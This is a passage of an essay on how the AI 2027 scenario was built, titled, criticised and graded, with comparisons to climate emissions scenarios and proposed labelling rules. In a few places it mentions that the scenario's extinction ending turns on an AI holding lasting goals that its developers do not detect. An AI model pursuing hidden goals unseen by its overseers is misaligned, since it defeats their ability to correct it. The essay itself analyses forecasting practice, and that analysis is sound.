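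Lifland checked the critique for factual errors, accepted some of it and agreed to change the write-up. In July 2025 he moved his own median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model. He still disagreed with titotal about method.

People also disagreed about how the model related to the story. Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, compared it to a rough calculation in the middle of a blog post to check that an idea isn't crazy. Kokotajlo thought this undersold the research but was somewhat accurate. He said the group wrote the scenario and the supplements at the same time, and that the year 2027 came from his own median, which rested on general arguments and a crude early version of the model. They would have rewritten the story if the finished model had made 2027 look implausible. By this account, they used the finished model to check the date rather than to derive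 it, but readers who saw a story alongside pages of simulations could easily have assumed that the date came from the simulations.

Yudkowsky objected to the title of AI 2027. He thought that putting a year in it was "pretending to be a prophet" and would damage the authors' credibility once 2027 came. He hadn't told them, because he didn't expect it to have any effect. Kokotajlo replied that the group had interviewed Yudkowsky early in the project and would probably have listened, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that staying silent may have been a mistake. Kokotajlo first recalled having preferred "What Superintelligence Looks Like", but then found that he had ranked it third in a vote among the authors, behind "What 2027 Looks Like" and "Crunchtime 2027". With hindsight, he thinks "What Superintelligence Looks Like" is the only one of the three that would have been better than the title they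 used. Somebody objected that this title would have been inaccurate, since only about seven paragraphs describe what superintelligence is like.

Another participant didn't think the title mattered much. In their view, nobody would criticize the authors over the year if AI had visibly transformed the world by the end of 2027, and calling it "AI 2029" wouldn't have prevented criticism if it hadn't. Yudkowsky refuses to forecast a date, but he has also invited people to infer one from what he says. He made a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan about whether the world would end by 2030, and once tweeted that children might not live to see kindergarten.

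### Is it fair to set a story in the likeliest year?

A critic on an online forum asked why the authors hadn't chosen 2029 or 2030, between Kokotajlo's median and Lifland's. He thought choosing the mode, 2027, was a little disingenuous, and he feared that once that year had passed, the public would dismiss everyone who warned about AI. Lifland answered that using the mode is fine if it lies roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors are open about it. He said the scenario was meant to express Kokotajlo's view, because giving one person the final say is better than writing by committee, and that the co-authors found 2027 plausible enough. On reflection, he thought it would have been reasonable to push for a date between his own view and Kokotajlo's.

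Someone else defended the choice with an analogy. A person might estimate that a project will take six months, even though the steps she can list add up to only four. The other two months allow for delays she can't name in advance. A story has to describe specific steps, so its author tends to write the four-month version. The critic replied that "as expected" ought to mean the six-month version.

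The critic was right, and the gap can be larger than it sounds. Suppose a story has five independent stages, each most likely to take four months but averaging six because delays can be long. An author who gives every stage its most likely length gets a story of 20 months. If the lengths follow a common lopsided distribution (a gamma distribution with shape 3), the most likely total is 28 months, and the chance of finishing within 20 is about 8%. When somebody raised this problem, Lifland explained that by "mode" he meant the most likely year for AGI to arrive, which avoids the problem. But he and his colleagues wrote the story period by period, so the intervals between events may still be too short.

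His defence depends on the authors being transparent. They were transparent to anyone who read the footnote or Alexander's blog, but the readers who needed to be told didn't read either one.

### Grading the early chapters

A forecast with dates has the advantage that people can check it. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), by an outside reader, found that the predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, and described progress as only about a month behind the scenario. But *AI 2027* came out in early April, so developments predicted to take about five months took about six, or roughly 83% of the predicted speed.

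Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario themselves, and the AI Futures Project published their grading on 12 February 2026. They concluded that events were moving at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* says that if this pace continued, the automated coder would arrive in 2028. The scenario has AI programmers surpassing the best humans in March 2027, 23 months after the scenario was published. At 65% of that pace, it would take 35 months, until about March 2028.

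This ignores that different parts of the scenario moved at different speeds. A critic pointed out that the 65% mostly reflected benchmark scores and data-centre construction. AI companies' revenue had reached 80% of the predicted level, but AI's acceleration of research, which drives all the scenario's events in 2027, had reached only 17%.

In November that measure seemed to reverse. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's estimates that AI is now making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is five months ahead of the scenario. But METR would not be surprised if total progress were anywhere between 1.3 and 3 times its old rate. At the low end, AI itself would be making progress only about 1.2 times as fast. That is slightly below the scenario's figure for early 2026, which is about 1.25 because AI speeds up research on algorithms by 50% and such research accounts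 for about half of all progress. METR's estimates are therefore consistent with reality being five months ahead of the scenario or many months behind it.

Even if the early chapters proved very accurate, that would be little evidence for the last one. The scenario warns, in the text that Manuel copied, that its forecast is much better grounded up to 2026 than afterwards. The early part largely extends existing trends, and someone who expected AI to level off in 2028 could have extended the same ones. The scenario also says that later developments could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster than it describes.

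The two endings, one in extinction and the other in survival, share every event until the story divides in the autumn of 2027. Even if all those events happened as described, they would not be evidence for one ending over the other. Which ending follows depends on what the AI wants and whether people find out in time, and readers cannot judge either from data centres or benchmark scores.

Checking the forecast was still worthwhile. If agents had stopped improving in 2025, the whole story would have become much less plausible. The authors took that risk, while most of Kokotajlo's critics have published nothing that anyone could grade. Kokotajlo told Sun on jasmi.news that 2027 would be "a mess", because the group would have been right about some things and wrong about others, and people would criticise it for the errors.

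### The same argument about the climate

Climate scientists had a similar dispute a generation earlier. In 2000 the UN's climate panel published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions, each based on a story about population, technology and trade. The panel called them images of the future, not predictions, and refused to say which were more likely. It then used them to project that the world would warm by 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100.

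In *What is "dangerous" climate change?* (2001), the climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that officials can't plan for a range of possible temperatures without some idea of the odds. If experts didn't supply probabilities, he argued, other people would invent their own and would probably treat every temperature in the range as equally likely. But the temperatures wouldn't be equally likely even if all the emissions scenarios were, and all the climate models too. Each number on a die is equally likely, but two dice add up to seven six times as often as they add up to twelve. In the same way, combining scenarios with models produces more results in the middle of the range than at its ends.

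Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001). They argued that natural scientists get probabilities from repeated measurements, but nobody can repeat the 21st century. Emissions depend on choices people have yet to make, and forecasts may influence those choices. They feared that probabilities would make expert opinion look like a scientific finding.

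Grübler and Nakicenovic were right that no one can calculate the odds of a climate treaty from a physical model, but refusing to give probabilities didn't stop readers from assuming them. Forecasters can partly solve this problem by making probabilities conditional on what people choose to do. A scientist can estimate how much warming would follow if governments adopted no new policies, and leave governments to decide whether to adopt any. Lifland and his colleagues do this when they forecast the arrival of the superhuman researcher on the assumption that nobody slows down.

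In *Improving the way we think about projecting future energy use and emissions of carbon dioxide* (2008), M. Granger Morgan and David Keith argued that detailed storylines, which planners write to widen the range of futures people consider, are more likely to narrow it. They reasoned that each added detail makes a story seem more probable and makes it harder to think of other ways to reach the same result. They relied on the same experiments by Tversky and Kahneman that critics now cite against *AI 2027*. Projections of energy use had long been overconfident, and Morgan and Keith thought that scenarios without probabilities would make the overconfidence worse. Their evidence came mainly from general research on judgement, so it doesn't measure how far the climate scenarios misled anyone.

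RCP8.5 is the highest of four pathways in the next set of scenarios, which climate modellers adopted around 2011. Its name refers to the extra heating it implies by 2100, 8.5 watts per square metre. Its developers chose a pathway higher than about 90% of the scenarios without climate policy in the literature. Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters, in *Emissions – the "business as usual" story is misleading* (2020), describe how scientists, officials and journalists came to present it as what would happen if nothing changed. RCP8.5 would require people to burn about five times as much coal by the end of the century. Hausfather and Peters thought existing policies would lead to roughly 3°C of warming, compared with nearly 5°C on RCP8.5.

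RCP8.5 could come to be read as a forecast without anyone lying. Modellers needed its figures years before other researchers had finished the accompanying social and economic stories, so many who used it knew little about its assumptions. An extreme pathway is also convenient for research because its effects stand out from natural variation. Researchers would call it "business as usual" in passing, and journalists would report their results as the expected future. Hausfather and Peters worried that exaggerating the likely warming could make people give up. They wanted researchers to label the pathway as an unlikely worst case but did not object to its use, since a worst case is useful for testing flood defences.

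A few months later Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 because the world's total emissions from 2005 to 2020 had matched it to within 1%. But the four pathways hardly differ in their first fifteen years, so matching the highest one over that period is weak evidence of whether coal use will quintuple by 2100. Giving *AI 2027* a good grade for 2025 has a similar problem.

### How to label a scenario

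These cases suggest four things that an author should state on the first page.

1. **What kind of scenario it is.** Rodriguez and Cox can say in a sentence that Plan A is a proposal and not a prediction. A text that mixes kinds should say which parts are which, as Yudkowsky and Soares do when they disown Sable's route and keep its ending.
2. **How probable the outcome is, apart from the story.** Any detailed story has a tiny probability, so the useful number is for the outcome, with its conditions. The author should give the mode and the median together and use the same statistic in every update. She should also name the outcome exactly. In an exchange quoted in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Lifland fears that humanity may soon "no longer be in control" of its future, and an OpenAI employee complains that some people use such phrases to mean extinction and others something much milder.
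3. **Which details carry the argument.** *AI 2027* has Vance winning the presidency in 2028, but Kokotajlo told Sun on jasmi.news that this was only the authors' best guess and that nobody should read much into it. The automation of AI research is different, because without it the rest of the story falls apart.
4. **What else could happen.** The two endings of *AI 2027* diverge only after AI has advanced extremely fast, so they don't cover a slow decade. The authors held a contest for other scenarios but received only about 15, mostly poor, so an author should probably expect to write the alternatives herself.

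A label that follows these rules can be short. For an invented scenario, it might read:

> This is our best guess at how AI will develop if nobody slows it down. We think there is a 15% chance that AI kills everyone by 2060, and less than a 1% chance that events follow this story even in outline. We think the most likely year for superhuman AI is 2030, and our median is 2034. The ending depends on the AI acquiring lasting goals that nobody detects. The companies, months and politicians could all be different. In the futures we consider more likely, progress stalls or developers notice the problem in time.

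The label won't undo the effect of a vivid story on its readers, but it would let a careful journalist report the right number. Less careful journalists will rely on the name. RCP8.5 is named for a quantity of heat and *AI 2027* for a date, and neither name indicates how likely its author thought the scenario was. A subtitle such as "a fast scenario" or "an unlikely worst case" would be less likely to be left out than a footnote.
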